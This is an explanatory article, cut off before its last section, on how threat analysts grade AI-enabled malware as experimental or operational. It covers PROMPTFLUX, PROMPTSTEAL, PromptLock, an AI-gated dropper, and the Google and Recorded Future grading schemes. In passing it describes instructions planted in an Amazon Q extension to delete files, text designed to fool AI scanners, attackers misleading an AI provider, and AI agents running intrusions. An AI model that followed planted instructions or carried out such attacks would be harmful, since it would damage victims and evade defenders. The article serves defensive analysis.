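# How threat intelligence separates experimentation from operational use of AI

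## What counts as experimental and what counts as operational?

Threat intelligence is the collection and analysis of evidence about who attacks computer systems, with what tools and how. In August 2025 the security company ESET (2025) announced PromptLock as the first known AI-powered ransomware (malicious software that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment). ESET soon learned that it was a research prototype from New York University. In July 2025, attackers had emailed PROMPTSTEAL, a program that steals documents, to Ukrainian government bodies. Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, linked the attackers with moderate confidence to APT28, a hacking group controlled by Russian special services, according to a notice from the state service that houses the team (SSSCIP, *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software*, 2025).

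PromptLock and PROMPTSTEAL each send fixed text instructions to a language model while running, then execute the code it returns. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) lists both in a table of malware with new AI capabilities, but gives PromptLock the status "Experimental" and PROMPTSTEAL the status "Observed in operations". The labels differ because of who ran each program and on whose machine, not because of how the code is designed. An analyst has to establish those facts from other evidence.

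### Who does the work, and from what evidence

Security companies do much of this work alongside selling protection. Government response teams such as CERT-UA, AI companies and university researchers also contribute.

Analysts' basic unit of evidence is the sample, a single file of suspected malware. They identify it by its hash, a fingerprint computed from the file's contents. Changing a single character produces a new hash, so slightly different builds of one program count as separate samples. Many samples, including ESET's PromptLock files, come from VirusTotal, a public service where anyone can upload a file for scanning and researchers look for new malware. An upload proves that someone had the file, but that person may have been a victim, a student, or the malware's author checking whether antivirus products would detect it.

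Telemetry, the records that security products send back from the machines and networks they protect, brings analysts closer to victims because they can search it for a file's hash and find computers where the file turned up. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, ran such a search for 405 samples in *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026). It left out test accounts so that customers' own trials would not be counted as attacks. The records cover only the vendor's customers, so the search misses files that never encountered one of its products.

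Incident responders reconstruct what an intruder did after a break-in. They learn more about that attack than anyone else, but they don't see attacks that nobody noticed. Other analysts read criminal forums where sellers advertise AI tools, though an advertised tool may not exist. AI companies have logs of what their account holders typed. These logs can reveal a tool while its author is still building it, before there is a victim or a sample to analyse, but they cover only the company's own service. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) drew on cases from Mandiant (Google's incident response business), activity on Google's model Gemini, and the group's own research.

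### How AI gets into malware

AI-written malware is malware that a model wrote, wholly or partly. Once built, it may have no further contact with AI. It runs like any other program, so its behaviour on a victim's machine may not reveal how it was written.

Malware can also call an AI model while it runs. In a runtime AI call, the program on the victim's machine sends a request over the internet to a model that a company hosts, then uses the reply. PROMPTSTEAL requests one-line Windows commands, runs them unchecked, and sends what they gather to its command-and-control server, the machine an attacker uses to direct malware and receive stolen data. The program can also use the reply to decide whether to continue. In an earlier article, Unit 42 analyzed a program that sends OpenAI's GPT-4 a description of the computer it is running on and installs the next stage of the attack only if the reply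 is that the environment is safe. These programs need an internet connection, a working account key, and a provider that has not noticed the misuse. Google, for instance, disabled the accounts and other assets behind PROMPTFLUX, an experimental program that called Gemini.

Malware that carried its own model would escape those constraints. Unit 42 knew of no such malware in the wild, and saw attackers struggling to get models onto target machines. Recorded Future's *AI Malware*, a threat intelligence company's overview with a timeline of cases that runs to late 2025, also found no confirmed example. PromptLock is not one, because it reaches a freely available model through Ollama, a separate program for running models, instead of containing its own. But an attacker may not need to bring a model. Google's Chrome browser now comes with a small one, Gemini Nano, which runs entirely on the user's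 device. In *Living off the Local Model*, Lucas (2026) controlled it from the host computer through a simulated intrusion that ended with a private key ready to steal. This was a researcher's demonstration with no victim, but it matters to the forecast because Unit 42 described a problem of getting models onto machines, and Google has already put this one there.

AI-branded malware is ordinary malware that uses the name of an AI product as a lure, such as a program that secretly mines cryptocurrency and has "ChatGPT" in its filename. Unit 42 included such files in its August 2026 collection, which covered anything with AI in its function, delivery or branding. Recorded Future counts only software that depends on generative AI for its development or when it runs, so it would exclude the miner. Two teams can therefore publish very different totals for "AI malware" even if they agree about what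 each file does.

Sometimes the AI works from the attacker's own computer and is not part of the malware. Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, reports that several groups have run open-source agent frameworks during intrusions. In these frameworks, a model finds and exploits simple weaknesses and changes tactics based on the target's responses. The files on the victim's machines may then contain no trace of AI.

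### Five questions inside one word

Operational use is use by an attacker against a real target that has not consented. The consent condition excludes professional testers, who break into systems with the owner's permission, often with the same tools as criminals. Experimental use is building, testing or demonstrating a tool, with no evidence of operational use. It includes proofs of concept, which are code written only to show that a technique works. Because the "experimental" classification depends on what analysts have found so far, later evidence can overturn it.

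In practice, the two terms overlap. Google described its November 2025 findings in three ways, some stronger than others. According to the full report, adversaries "are deploying novel AI-enabled malware in active operations". Joyce, the vice-president in charge of the work, wrote in *Recent advances in how threat actors use AI tools* that they were "experimenting with deploying" it. A short public notice described them as "experimenting with novel AI-enabled operations". Depending on which version they read, readers could conclude that a new kind of attack was already under way or that there had only been a few trials.

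It helps to break the word "operational" into separate questions. The list below is a working frame, not an industry standard.

1. Did AI play any part at all?
2. Does the AI part work?
3. Did an attacker aim the tool at a real target?
4. Did the AI part make a difference?
5. Did attackers use the tool repeatedly?

It can be hard to decide whether a piece of malware counts as using AI. Akamai, a network security company, examined malware whose traffic looks like requests to a chat model, and judged the resemblance to be camouflage. Tanium summarises a case in which Microsoft found a backdoor that relayed its commands through an OpenAI service instead of the attacker's own server. Google's table of AI-capable malware includes FRUITSHELL, whose AI element is a block of text intended to get it past defenders' AI scanners. For the attackers themselves, the answer may always be yes. In ITPro's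 *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, makes the assumption in the title. If he is right, learning that an attacker uses AI tells us little, and the question is worth asking only about a particular tool.

A program can include an AI feature that does nothing. Programmers call code that never runs, or whose result is never used, dead code. Unit 42 describes a program that steals browser cookies, system information and lists of the victim's files. It also gets the name of an evasion technique from a model, but it only writes the name to a log and never uses it. Because the stealing works, an analyst who ran the program and saw data leave the machine could easily credit the AI with the theft.

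Whether malware has been used against a target is a separate question from how good its code is. *The Closed Quorum* (Fetterman, 2026) describes CLOSEDQUORUM, a Windows program that Cisco's Talos research group found, as able to run its own command and control without a human operator. Decipher's *Researchers Find Windows Malware With Autonomous C2 Functionality* (2026) reports that it uses several language models to choose its actions and that its deployment is unconfirmed. *NIK C2* (Raghuprasad, 2026) reports that Talos observed another AI-integrated attack framework "in the wild", but analysts use that phrase both for a file circulating outside the laboratory and for an attack on a victim. Only the second would meet the definition of operational use.

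Judging whether AI made a difference to an attack means comparing it with the same attack without AI, which never took place. A malware sample is therefore rarely enough to show that it did. PROMPTSTEAL's developers could have written the commands into the program themselves, as is usual, and the model may have contributed little to the theft. Google's analysts make a stronger case for the agent frameworks. They say that attackers still rely on stolen credentials and unpatched systems, but that the frameworks exploit these weaknesses at a new speed and scale. This difference may show up in the number of victims, or only in the hours the attacker has to work.

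Google found a framework called exploit_agent on an exposed server. The framework drafts attacks from newly published software fixes and launches them with no human in the loop. A comment in its configuration labelled it a "pilot", but the same server held data stolen from victims. This is operational use by the definition above, even though the person running it considered it an experiment. Repeated use also distinguishes operations from trials. Markovic reports that the FBI warned on 13 November 2026 that attackers had used ARTEX, an open-source security testing tool, since at least August against organisations in finance, government, healthcare and other sectors.

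An invented case shows how the answers can differ. A gang emails a password stealer to three hundred accounting firms, and staff at forty of them open it. Before sending the stolen passwords to the gang, the program sends a hosted AI model a list of the websites they belong to, and the model ranks the sites by likely value. The ranking is sensible, but the program sends the gang every password anyway. The gang sells them in bulk and returns to its older stealer for the next campaign because the new one was slow. The AI ranking worked and the targets were real, but it made no difference to any victim, and the gang used the tool only once. A report could accurately describe this as an AI malware attack on accountants or as a gang dropping AI after one try.

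If AI played no part in an operation, the questions of whether the AI worked or mattered don't apply, but the questions about targets and repetition still do. For example, AI-branded malware that uses no AI can hit thousands of people repeatedly.

### Who needs the distinction

The answers affect where defenders should spend money. Unit 42 found that none of the AI-enabled samples it studied called for a new method of detection, because AI had changed how people wrote the code but not how it behaved. A company that faces only this kind of malware can keep its existing defences. But a framework like exploit_agent finds flaws by comparing a web application's code before and after a fix, so a company that takes weeks to install fixes is exposed for longer than before, whatever detection products it owns.

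An AI company has to judge what requests are for when it cancels accounts or trains its models to refuse. Google describes attackers who claimed their questions were for a capture-the-flag contest, a practice hacking competition. The same questions would have been harmless from a real contestant. A company that treats every prototype as an attack will obstruct researchers like those at New York University. If it waits for victims before acting, it misses the stage when its logs are most useful.

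Before considering the evidence on one case, forecasters want a base rate, meaning how common something is in a defined group. Each of the five questions defines the group differently, and lists of incidents do not always keep these groups separate. AI Incident Database's *UAC-0001 cyberattacks on the security and defense sector* (2025) covers PROMPTSTEAL under CERT-UA's name for it, LAMEHUG. OECD's *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025), an entry in another public monitor, covers PromptLock, with a remark that the prototype has caused no actual harm. Counting entries would give the two equal weight, though they bear on different forecasts. *Ransomware 3.0* (2025), the paper behind PromptLock, is evidence that even modest open models could carry out an extortion attack from start to finish under controlled conditions. Its prototype left out spreading through a network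 and advanced ways of avoiding detection. PROMPTSTEAL is evidence that a state-backed group thought it worth trying a runtime call to an AI model in an attack on a government. Neither case gives the rate at which prototypes turn into attacks.

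## How do analysts grade AI use in malware?

Analysts seldom answer the five questions separately in threat reports. They usually give each piece of malware a single label or number, and readers have to work out which question it refers to. Google and Recorded Future have each published such a scheme, and the two schemes grade several of the same programs.

### Google's status column

The November 2025 table from Google Threat Intelligence Group covers five malware families, which are groups of samples that share the same underlying code. It lists PROMPTFLUX and PromptLock as "Experimental", and FRUITSHELL, QUIETVAULT and PROMPTSTEAL as "Observed in operations". Google did not define either status. QUIETVAULT steals software developers' access tokens for GitHub, a code-hosting site, and npm, a public library of JavaScript packages.

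The column comes closest to showing whether an attacker aimed the tool at a real target, but it doesn't show whether the AI part worked or mattered. Google says QUIETVAULT steals tokens and also prompts AI tools already installed on the victim's computer to search for other secrets. Its "Observed in operations" label covers the whole program, so a reader can't tell whether the AI search ever found anything.

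Above the table, Google announced a "new operational phase of AI abuse" and said it involved tools that change their behaviour while running. FRUITSHELL doesn't fit that description, because it calls no model. PROMPTFLUX, whose author wanted it to rewrite its own code, fits best, but Google classed it as experimental. That leaves QUIETVAULT and PROMPTSTEAL, which Google called its first observation of malware querying a language model in live operations. That observation is newsworthy, but two programs are weak evidence of a new phase.

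Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, was more cautious in an interview for *AI Autopsy* (O'Flaherty, 2025), saying that "most of this is experimental", though he expected it to become practical before long. Three operational families out of five is hard to reconcile with "most", unless he was judging the AI features and not the programs that contain them. Other experts in the article disagreed about how much the findings mattered. Tony Gee, a security consultant, called them "pretty minor", partly because he doubted that PROMPTFLUX's AI feature could work. Rik Ferguson of the security company Forescout thought the findings were the first to show AI operating inside an attack. Both could be right, since an attack can include AI that is of little use.

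Google Threat Intelligence Group dropped the status column from its May 2026 table, which lists four malware families by how AI helps them avoid detection. PROMPTFLUX appears next to CANFAIL, which Google had seen in intrusions against Ukrainian organisations. A count of AI malware based on this table would miss the difference in status between the two.

### Recorded Future's five levels

Recorded Future proposed its AI Malware Maturity Model, or AIM3, to help defenders separate real AI threats from marketing. It has five levels:

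1. **Experimenting:** attackers, researchers or academics build prototypes and toy examples.
2. **Adopting:** attackers use generative AI for familiar jobs, such as writing phishing emails, researching targets and writing code.
3. **Optimizing:** attackers build AI into the attack itself, for instance to generate commands or adapt code in near real time.
4. **Transforming:** AI-first frameworks plan and carry out several steps, with a human still involved.
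5. **Scaling:** AI agents run whole campaigns with no human oversight.

The table below gives the level of each case on Recorded Future's list. The last column, which is not part of the model, shows whether Recorded Future or Google described an attack.

| Case | Level | Recorded Future's reason | Attack on a real target |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalTerminal | 1 | Early prototype, almost certainly not hostile | None described |
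| PROMPTFLUX | 1 | Google's "experimental" label | None described |
| PromptLock | 1 | Prototype for an academic paper | None described |
| FRUITSHELL | 2 | Author wrote it with AI scanners in mind | Yes, but no details |
| Amazon Q extension | 2 | Malicious instructions for an AI assistant, with errors | Shipped in one version, but did not run properly |
| OSSTUN | 2 | Chinese state hackers used Gemini to develop it | None described |
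| PROMPTSTEAL | 3 | APT28 used AI within its attack | Yes, in Ukraine |
| HexStrike | 3 | Calls models and uses agents | Yes, in Google's 2026 reports |
| Villager | 3 | Calls models and uses agents | None described |
| QUIETVAULT | 3 | Successful use of a model in the attack | Yes |
| Espionage campaign using Claude Code | 4 | AI agents did most of the work, with some human decisions | Yes |

From Level 2 upwards, the number mainly reflects how deeply AI is built into the tool or the attack. For example, HexStrike is an open-source framework for penetration testing, meaning authorised break-ins, in which AI agents operate conventional security tools. Recorded Future put it at Level 3 without describing any attack. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that APT31, a hacking group based in China, had tried HexStrike in work against specific US targets. Google's May report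 described a suspected China-linked group deploying it against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. Recorded Future's reason for Level 3 applied equally before and after those attacks.

Suppose a gang writes ransomware with a chatbot's help and uses it to extort fifty companies. The finished program doesn't use AI, and writing code is one of the familiar jobs in Level 2, so the gang ranks below a testing framework that nobody has misused. A security team that set its priorities by level would give the gang lower priority than the framework. FunkSec, a real ransomware gang, is a candidate for Level 2 because researchers believe a model helped write its software.

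Ranking by depth can still be defended. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that technical skill no longer separated high-risk actors from low-risk ones, and that the difference was now orchestration, meaning how far they had AI coordinate the work. If that is right, the step from Level 3 to Level 4 marks a real increase in danger. But Anthropic was comparing people it had already caught misusing its models, so its finding doesn't show that a framework is dangerous before an attacker uses it.

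Level 1 follows a different rule, based on a tool's origin. PromptLock and PROMPTSTEAL both run instructions that a model writes during the attack, which matches Level 3, but Recorded Future put PromptLock at Level 1 because it came from an academic paper. HexStrike and Villager, a similar framework from the China-based project Cyberspike, began as testing tools, yet both got Level 3. Recorded Future could argue that these are usable products and PromptLock was a prototype. Even so, a reader who sees only the number can't tell whether it reflects a tool's design or its origin.

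The levels also don't reflect whether the AI part works. One version of the code editor extension for Amazon Q, Amazon's AI coding assistant, contained planted instructions to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Syntax errors stopped the instructions from running properly, but they still got Level 2, the same as working uses of AI.

The levels also don't show whether AI made a difference. Recorded Future wrote that QUIETVAULT used AI to exploit weaknesses in GitHub's automation service and steal credentials. Google described the AI as an extra search on top of the token theft, which implies that the attackers would have got the tokens without it.

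Recorded Future's main finding is that most AI malware so far is at Levels 1 to 3, including ten of the eleven cases on its list. This is a fair answer to headlines about autonomous super-malware, but it doesn't show how often attackers use AI on victims, because those levels include both a university prototype and a Russian attack on the Ukrainian government.

Recorded Future found no verified Level 5 case, but its list ends in late 2025. Google has since described exploit_agent, a framework that turns newly published software fixes into attacks. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, treats it as a first of its kind. Exploit_agent goes beyond Level 4, which assumes a human stays involved. Level 5 requires AI to handle planning, execution and persistence (keeping access after the break-in). Markovic reports that the server also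 held scripts for planting webshells, hidden pages that give an intruder control of a website, and that the operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education sites. He does not report that the AI chose those targets or ran those scripts. On the published evidence, exploit_agent falls between Levels 4 and 5.

A second candidate has the same gap. ITPro describes a criminal who used an AI coding chatbot to plan, build and run a mass theft of credentials in under six hours. The AI managed the scanning and fixed problems as they arose, but it worked from a simple prompt and a set of prepared instructions.

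### FRUITSHELL, a tester's script or an attacker's tool

FRUITSHELL is the hardest of these programs to grade. It is a reverse shell, a script that lets someone run commands on a compromised computer by making that computer connect to theirs. Google called it publicly available and "Observed in operations", while Recorded Future described it as a script for penetration testers.

In January 2025, Tihanyi posted a script labelled "The Fruit Shell for Pentesters" in *PSSW100AVB*, a public collection of scripts for penetration testers. This is probably the program in Google's table, since the name and description match, although neither company names the program's author.

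Both descriptions can be true, because Recorded Future was describing the script's intended users and Google was describing what somebody did with it. A hired tester who runs the script on a client's network may leave much the same traces as a criminal. Google may have ruled out an authorised test, but outsiders can't check because it named no victim, date or attacker for FRUITSHELL, although it did for PROMPTSTEAL.

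The evidence on the other four questions is no better. FRUITSHELL's only link to AI is text meant to fool defenders' scanners, and Google did not report whether it ever did so during an attack. The script would give an intruder control of a machine even without that text. Google also gave no count of incidents. An analyst counting malware that calls a model should leave FRUITSHELL out, which changes Google's total from three operational families out of five to two out of four.

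### How sure the analyst is

A status or level also conceals how confident the analyst was in assigning it. Intelligence agencies use set phrases for this. US Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets standards for American intelligence analysis, ties words to ranges of probability:

| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
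| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

Confidence is separate from likelihood and describes how good the evidence and reasoning behind a judgement are. For example, an analyst can have high confidence that a fair coin has a roughly even chance of landing heads. To avoid confusion, the directive tells analysts not to combine a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

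Security companies use much of this vocabulary, often without the percentages. Recorded Future judged that MalTerminal, a prototype that uses a model to write malicious code, was "almost certainly" non-hostile because it also produces an analysis report on the malware it makes. Under the directive, that phrase would mean a probability of at least 95%. A single feature is weak evidence for such a strong claim, since a criminal might also want to know how an analyst would see the code.

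Analysts tend to drop these qualifications when they assign a grade. Google wrote that PROMPTFLUX was "likely" still in development, but labeled it only "Experimental" in its table. Recorded Future noted that PROMPTSTEAL was linked to APT28 with moderate confidence, then cited APT28's use of AI, without qualification, as its reason for assigning Level 3.

A confidence level also applies to one claim at a time. In May 2026 Google had high confidence that criminals had used AI to find a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to its maker, and develop an exploit for it. In its summary, Google announced the first case of an attacker "using" such an exploit, then added that Google's discovery "may have prevented its use". The high confidence applied to AI's role in developing the exploit, and Google reported only a plan to use it against victims.

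Readers can judge a vendor's claim with the Admiralty code, a grading system common in NATO militaries. It gives each piece of information a letter for the source's reliability and a number for the claim's credibility. The letter runs from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable), and the number runs from 1 (confirmed by independent sources) to 5 (improbable). An F means the analyst cannot judge the source, and a 6 means the analyst cannot judge the claim. Rating the two separately keeps a source's good reputation from lending weight to a poorly supported claim.

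Google's claim that FRUITSHELL was "Observed in operations" merits a B for the source and a 3 for the information. The B, "usually reliable", is reasonable because Google investigates break-ins through Mandiant, and Ukraine's response team separately reported the PROMPTSTEAL attacks. An A would be generous, because Google sells security services and benefits when customers worry about new threats. The 3, "possibly true", fits because criminals often pick up free tools, but Google published no details and Recorded Future's entry adds no sighting of its own. More companies copying FRUITSHELL into their lists would not add a second source of evidence.

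The result is B3, though another analyst might choose B2, "probably true". Google's claim that attackers used PROMPTSTEAL gets B1 because the Ukrainian report confirms it. The code suits claims that another witness could confirm, but it works poorly for Google's "new operational phase", which is an interpretation of several sightings.

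## Does the AI feature in the code do anything?

Google's status column and Recorded Future's levels both leave out whether the AI part of a program works. A reverse engineer, an analyst who takes a finished program apart to learn what it does, can often settle this from the sample alone, without knowing who wrote it or whether anyone used it in an attack. The work combines reading the code with running it on an isolated machine. Four tests cover most cases:

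1. Can the program reach the AI code when it runs?
2. Does the call to the model succeed?
3. Does the program use the model's reply, or only record it?
4. Does the program behave differently because of the reply?

The order saves effort, because code that never runs can't call a model, and a reply that never arrives can't change anything.

### Getting a reply

Malware authors often switch off code by turning it into a comment, which the computer skips. A script reaches the victim's machine as the text its author wrote, so an analyst can read the disabled lines. A compiler drops comments when it translates source code into machine instructions, so in compiled malware analysts look instead for functions that no other part of the program calls.

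Even if the AI code runs, its call to the model needs a live account key, a model that the provider still offers and a server that answers. Developers tend to write the key and the instructions for the model directly into the program, where analysts can search for them. *LLM-Enabled Malware In the Wild*, by Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro, describes how their team at the security company SentinelOne spent a year searching VirusTotal and found more than 7,000 samples containing over 6,000 different keys. A key shows that somebody planned a call, but not that the call worked or that the file was malicious, so the team also looked for written instructions and used language models to judge the intent behind them.

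That search led to MalTerminal, a prototype that asks GPT-4 to write ransomware or a reverse shell. It contacts an OpenAI address that the company marked for retirement in early November 2023. The team inferred that MalTerminal was written before then, according to The Hacker News (2025), which would probably make it the earliest known malware to call a language model. The call might fail if an analyst ran MalTerminal today, even though it could have worked when the program was new. Copies of PROMPTFLUX have the same problem because Google has disabled the assets behind it. A failed call is therefore weak evidence that the AI feature never worked, unless the analyst knows how old the sample is and whether the provider has intervened.

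A successful connection to what looks like an AI service also doesn't prove that malware uses AI. Akamai examined malware that used a web address with the same ending as OpenAI's chat service, but the malware's requests had no account key, model name or messages. Akamai compared them with its customers' traffic to 151 addresses with that ending, and all of that traffic resembled the standard format. It concluded that the malware's address was a disguise, but said the attacker could in theory have had a model on the other end.

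SesameOp, the backdoor that relayed commands through OpenAI, is a harder case because the OpenAI service was real and the key worked. Microsoft found it while investigating an incident in July 2025. Decipher's *Google* (2025) reports that the account behind it had made only limited calls and had not otherwise used OpenAI's models. A company's network records would show successful traffic to an AI provider, but the commands came from the attacker, not a model.

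### Using the reply

Some programs act directly on the model's reply, whatever its quality. HONESTCUE, which Google Threat Intelligence Group observed in September 2025, asks Gemini for source code, compiles it and runs it in memory without saving a file. PROMPTSPY, an Android backdoor, sends Gemini a description of what is on the screen. Gemini returns an action and a position, and the malware performs the tap or swipe, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's May 2026 report.

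*The Future of Malware is LLM-powered*, by the cloud security company Netskope, describes tests in which researchers persuaded GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 to write malicious code, but the code was ineffective. Both models are now old, so the result is a poor guide to what malware would get from a current model. It is still relevant to the two programs that Unit 42 analysed, because they call the same two models.

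An analyst can check whether the model's reply makes a difference by redirecting the program to a stand-in server, sending it different replies, and comparing what it does. Many programs also contain a default for when the call to the model fails. If the program does much the same thing with the default as with a real reply, the model contributes very little.

### PROMPTFLUX, with the update switched off

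Google's analysts found PROMPTFLUX, a Windows script, while scanning VirusTotal uploads for code that contacts Gemini, according to Axios' *AI-powered malware is here* (2025). One module, which the script's author named "Thinking Robot", periodically asks Gemini for new code that would get past antivirus software. The script's author requested the latest release of the model instead of a fixed version so that the script would be less likely to break when Google retired an old one.

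In the version of PROMPTFLUX that Google Threat Intelligence Group described, the module could call Gemini, but the program only saved the replies to a log. A separate function was supposed to replace the program's own code with the code Gemini returned, but the author had commented it out. PROMPTFLUX therefore passes the second test but fails the third.

Google thought the program was still in development or testing because some incomplete features were commented out and the author had limited the number of calls to Gemini. The limit is weaker evidence, because an attacker with real victims might also want to save money or avoid the provider's notice. The rest of the program was conventional. It ran a decoy installer, saved itself in the Windows Startup folder so that it would run again, and tried to copy itself to removable drives and shared network folders. Google saw no sign that the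 program, in its current state, could compromise a device or network.

Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, thought even this gave the program too much credit. In a LinkedIn post quoted by The Hacker News (2025), a security news site, he made three objections besides pointing out the disabled function:

- The instructions assume that Gemini knows how to evade antivirus software, and he said it doesn't.
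- Nothing in the program ensures that the new code differs from the old.
- Nothing checks that the new code works.

Hutchins later redacted part of the post (Assured Intelligence, 2025), so he may not stand by all of it. The objection about Gemini's knowledge may not hold for a newer model. The objection about sameness is fairly weak, since models often word the same answer differently, although the program never checks that they have. The lack of a working check is the most serious objection, because the problem gets worse with every rewrite.

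Google found another version of PROMPTFLUX that asked Gemini to rewrite the entire script every hour. If each rewrite had a 95% chance of producing a script that still runs, and one broken script ended the chain, the chance of surviving 24 rewrites would be 0.95^24, or about 29%. With a 99% success rate, the chance would be 79% for a day and 18% for a week. These success rates are invented, but they show why a malware author would need to check each rewrite or use a very reliable model. The instructions in this version told Gemini to carry over the decoy, the key and the rewriting logic. Google took that to mean each new copy would remain viable, but Gemini could still return broken code.

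Hutchins and Google were partly answering different questions. Google argued that the disabled function and the log "clearly" showed that the author wanted to build a script that evolves, while Hutchins was judging whether the script could do so. The author could have had that goal without being close to reaching it.

Some summaries left out this distinction. Google's November 2025 table describes rewriting as PROMPTFLUX's primary capability but doesn't mention that the malware's author had disabled the function that applied the new code. Google's May 2026 report cites PROMPTFLUX as an example of malware that changes its code to get past older security controls. Axios wrote that it "uses Gemini to rewrite its own source code". A reader who saw only these descriptions would think that PROMPTFLUX had passed all four tests.

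### The infostealer with "AI theater"

The information stealer that Unit 42 described in March 2026 gets further, since nothing in its AI code is switched off. Unit 42 found three nearly identical samples. Each contains four functions that call GPT-3.5-Turbo:

| What the function asks for | What the program does with the reply |
|---|---|
| The name of a technique for evading detection | Writes it to a log |
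| A delay of between 1 and 5 seconds | Waits that long |
| The name of a technique for disguising its traffic | Writes it to a log |
| A short, professional-sounding message | Adds it to the header of the request that carries the stolen data |

The two technique names fail the third test because Unit 42 found no code in the program that carries out either technique, and no reply from the model that the program could run. One output file could easily mislead an analyst into thinking the program follows the model's advice, because it contains a timestamp in Base64, a common way of encoding data as text, next to a reply from the model recommending Base64. Unit 42 found no code connecting the two.

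The delay and the message pass the third test, and they slightly change how the program behaves. But if the model doesn't answer, the program waits two seconds, which is within the range it asked the model for. The message goes in a header that has no effect on the theft, beside another header labeling the request as AI-enhanced. Unit 42 thought the calls to the model did the attacker more harm than good, because they create extra traffic that defenders are likely to notice.

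The ordinary stealing code works, but these samples send the stolen data to an address on the same computer, so nothing would reach an attacker until the author put in the address of a real server. Unit 42 suggested that the author had built the program for local testing or never intended to use it.

The program writes a log that ticks off fourteen AI features, including "Machine Learning", and ends by declaring the integration "100% OPERATIONAL", but the log mainly shows what its author chose to print. Unit 42 called the arrangement "AI theater" and attributed it to early testing or a lack of skill. The three samples have the same functions, so there is no sign that the author developed the AI part between builds, though three builds aren't many to judge from.

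### A dropper that waits for the model's verdict

Unit 42's other program is a dropper, which is malware that installs other malware. It collects the computer's name, its running programs, network details, connected USB devices and how long the machine has been on, and sends this information to GPT-4. GPT-4 returns a yes or no on whether the environment is safe, a confidence score and a reason. The dropper continues only if the answer is yes, in which case it launches Sliver, an open-source framework made for testers who imitate attackers.

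This program passes all four tests because a different reply leads to a different action. The log excerpt that Unit 42 published contains two refusals and no launch. In one, GPT-4 refused with full confidence because the program's survey had come back empty. In the other, it refused because the computer was running Sysmon, a Microsoft monitoring tool that defenders often install. The program then prepared to try again.

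Malware authors have long made this decision with fixed lists of programs to avoid, and any sensible list would include Sysmon. The published log therefore doesn't show that the model decided better than a list would have. Unit 42 saw another possible advantage in leaving such a list out of the code, where defenders could read it to find out what the author is hiding from. This helps only partly, because the program contains the instructions to GPT-4, which name the kinds of evidence to consider, such as security software and remote sessions.

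The Sliver payload is also labeled "AI-powered" in the log. Unit 42 found that only the step before the payload used AI.

Unit 42 found both programs through public sources and describes no victim of the dropper. The dropper's AI feature works, but the dropper is still experimental by the definition of operational use.

### CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, where dead code is camouflage

A program can contain a lot of useless code and still be finished. CANFAIL is full of code that does nothing, yet The Hacker News (2026) reports that a group with possible links to Russian intelligence used it against Ukrainian defence, military, government and energy bodies. In some campaigns, the group posed as Ukrainian energy companies. Its emails, apparently written with a language model, linked to a Google Drive archive containing a script disguised as a PDF. When opened, the script showed a fake error message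 while it fetched and ran the next stage of the attack.

Google Threat Intelligence Group found comments in CANFAIL that it attributed to a language model. The comments identify blocks of code that the program doesn't use. Because the comments were explanatory in style, the group judged it likely that the attackers had asked a model for large amounts of inert code to disguise the malicious part. The comments survived because CANFAIL is a script. If the author had compiled it, analysts would have had to trace the code to find the unused blocks.

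LONGSTREAM, a program that downloads other malware, contains blocks of coherent code for administrative tasks unrelated to downloading. For example, Google counted 32 checks of whether the computer was on daylight saving time. This unnecessary code is there to make the script look like routine system maintenance.

Under the four tests, the inert code shows no model answering a request, because the model had finished its work before the attack began. AI could still have had an effect, since the inert code is meant to influence the people or tools that inspect the file. The useful comparison is how often scanners catch the program with and without that code. Google didn't publish that comparison. It listed both programs under "junk code insertion" in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. An attacker can insert junk without AI, but a model can produce a lot of plausible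 junk very quickly.

### Telling unfinished code from leftovers and filler

Code that does nothing may be unfinished, left over from an earlier version, or included as cover. These possibilities have very different implications for whether the program is ready to use. The signs below are rules of thumb.

| Kind of dead code | Signs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unfinished feature | Fits the program's purpose; the parts around it already run; changes between builds | PROMPTFLUX's self-update |
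| Leftover | Fits an earlier purpose or a missing companion tool; older builds use it; newer ones ignore it | Possibly the screen-control command in Akamai's sample |
| Deliberate filler | Has nothing to do with the purpose; bulky or repetitive; removing it changes nothing the program does | LONGSTREAM's daylight-saving checks |

It usually makes sense to start with the feature's purpose. A function for rewriting malware fits an author who wants to evade detection, but daylight saving has no obvious place in a downloader. After that, comparing builds is the best guide, because an unfinished feature should change as the author works on it, while a leftover should stay the same. A single sample can be impossible to classify.

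For example, the remote-access tool that Akamai examined has a command that changes the settings of TightVNC, a separate program for controlling a computer remotely. Akamai thought the attackers might expect victims to have TightVNC already, or that the command might belong to an earlier or later stage of the attack. In the first case the command would be a working feature, and in the others it could be left over or unfinished. Another command, for managing the Windows registry, appeared to have no code behind it. But the tool has more than twenty other commands that together give an attacker full control of a computer, so one empty command is no reason to call the tool a prototype.

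Signs of testing need the same care. In its August 2026 study, Unit 42 found that many proof-of-concept samples pointed to the local machine or a private network and contained detailed debug logging, which it said no working attacker would leave on. Some ransomware samples demanded payment to the address linked to Bitcoin's first block. That is strong evidence of testing, because nobody can recover money sent there. A local address is also good evidence, at least for that build.

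The rule about logs has at least one exception. Google's February 2026 report describes COINBAIT, a phishing kit that imitates a cryptocurrency exchange to steal login details. Its source code contains detailed logging messages that track each password attempt. Google linked some of the activity with high confidence to a criminal group. Models often add messages like these to the code they write, and a careless attacker may not remove them. As more attackers use AI to write code, detailed logs will become less useful as a sign of testing.

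Comments and log messages can be wrong about the code. The infostealer's log was wrong about its AI features, and a comment that marks a block as unused could be wrong too. An analyst can check by tracing whether anything calls the block, or by removing it and running the program again.

### What the next build could change

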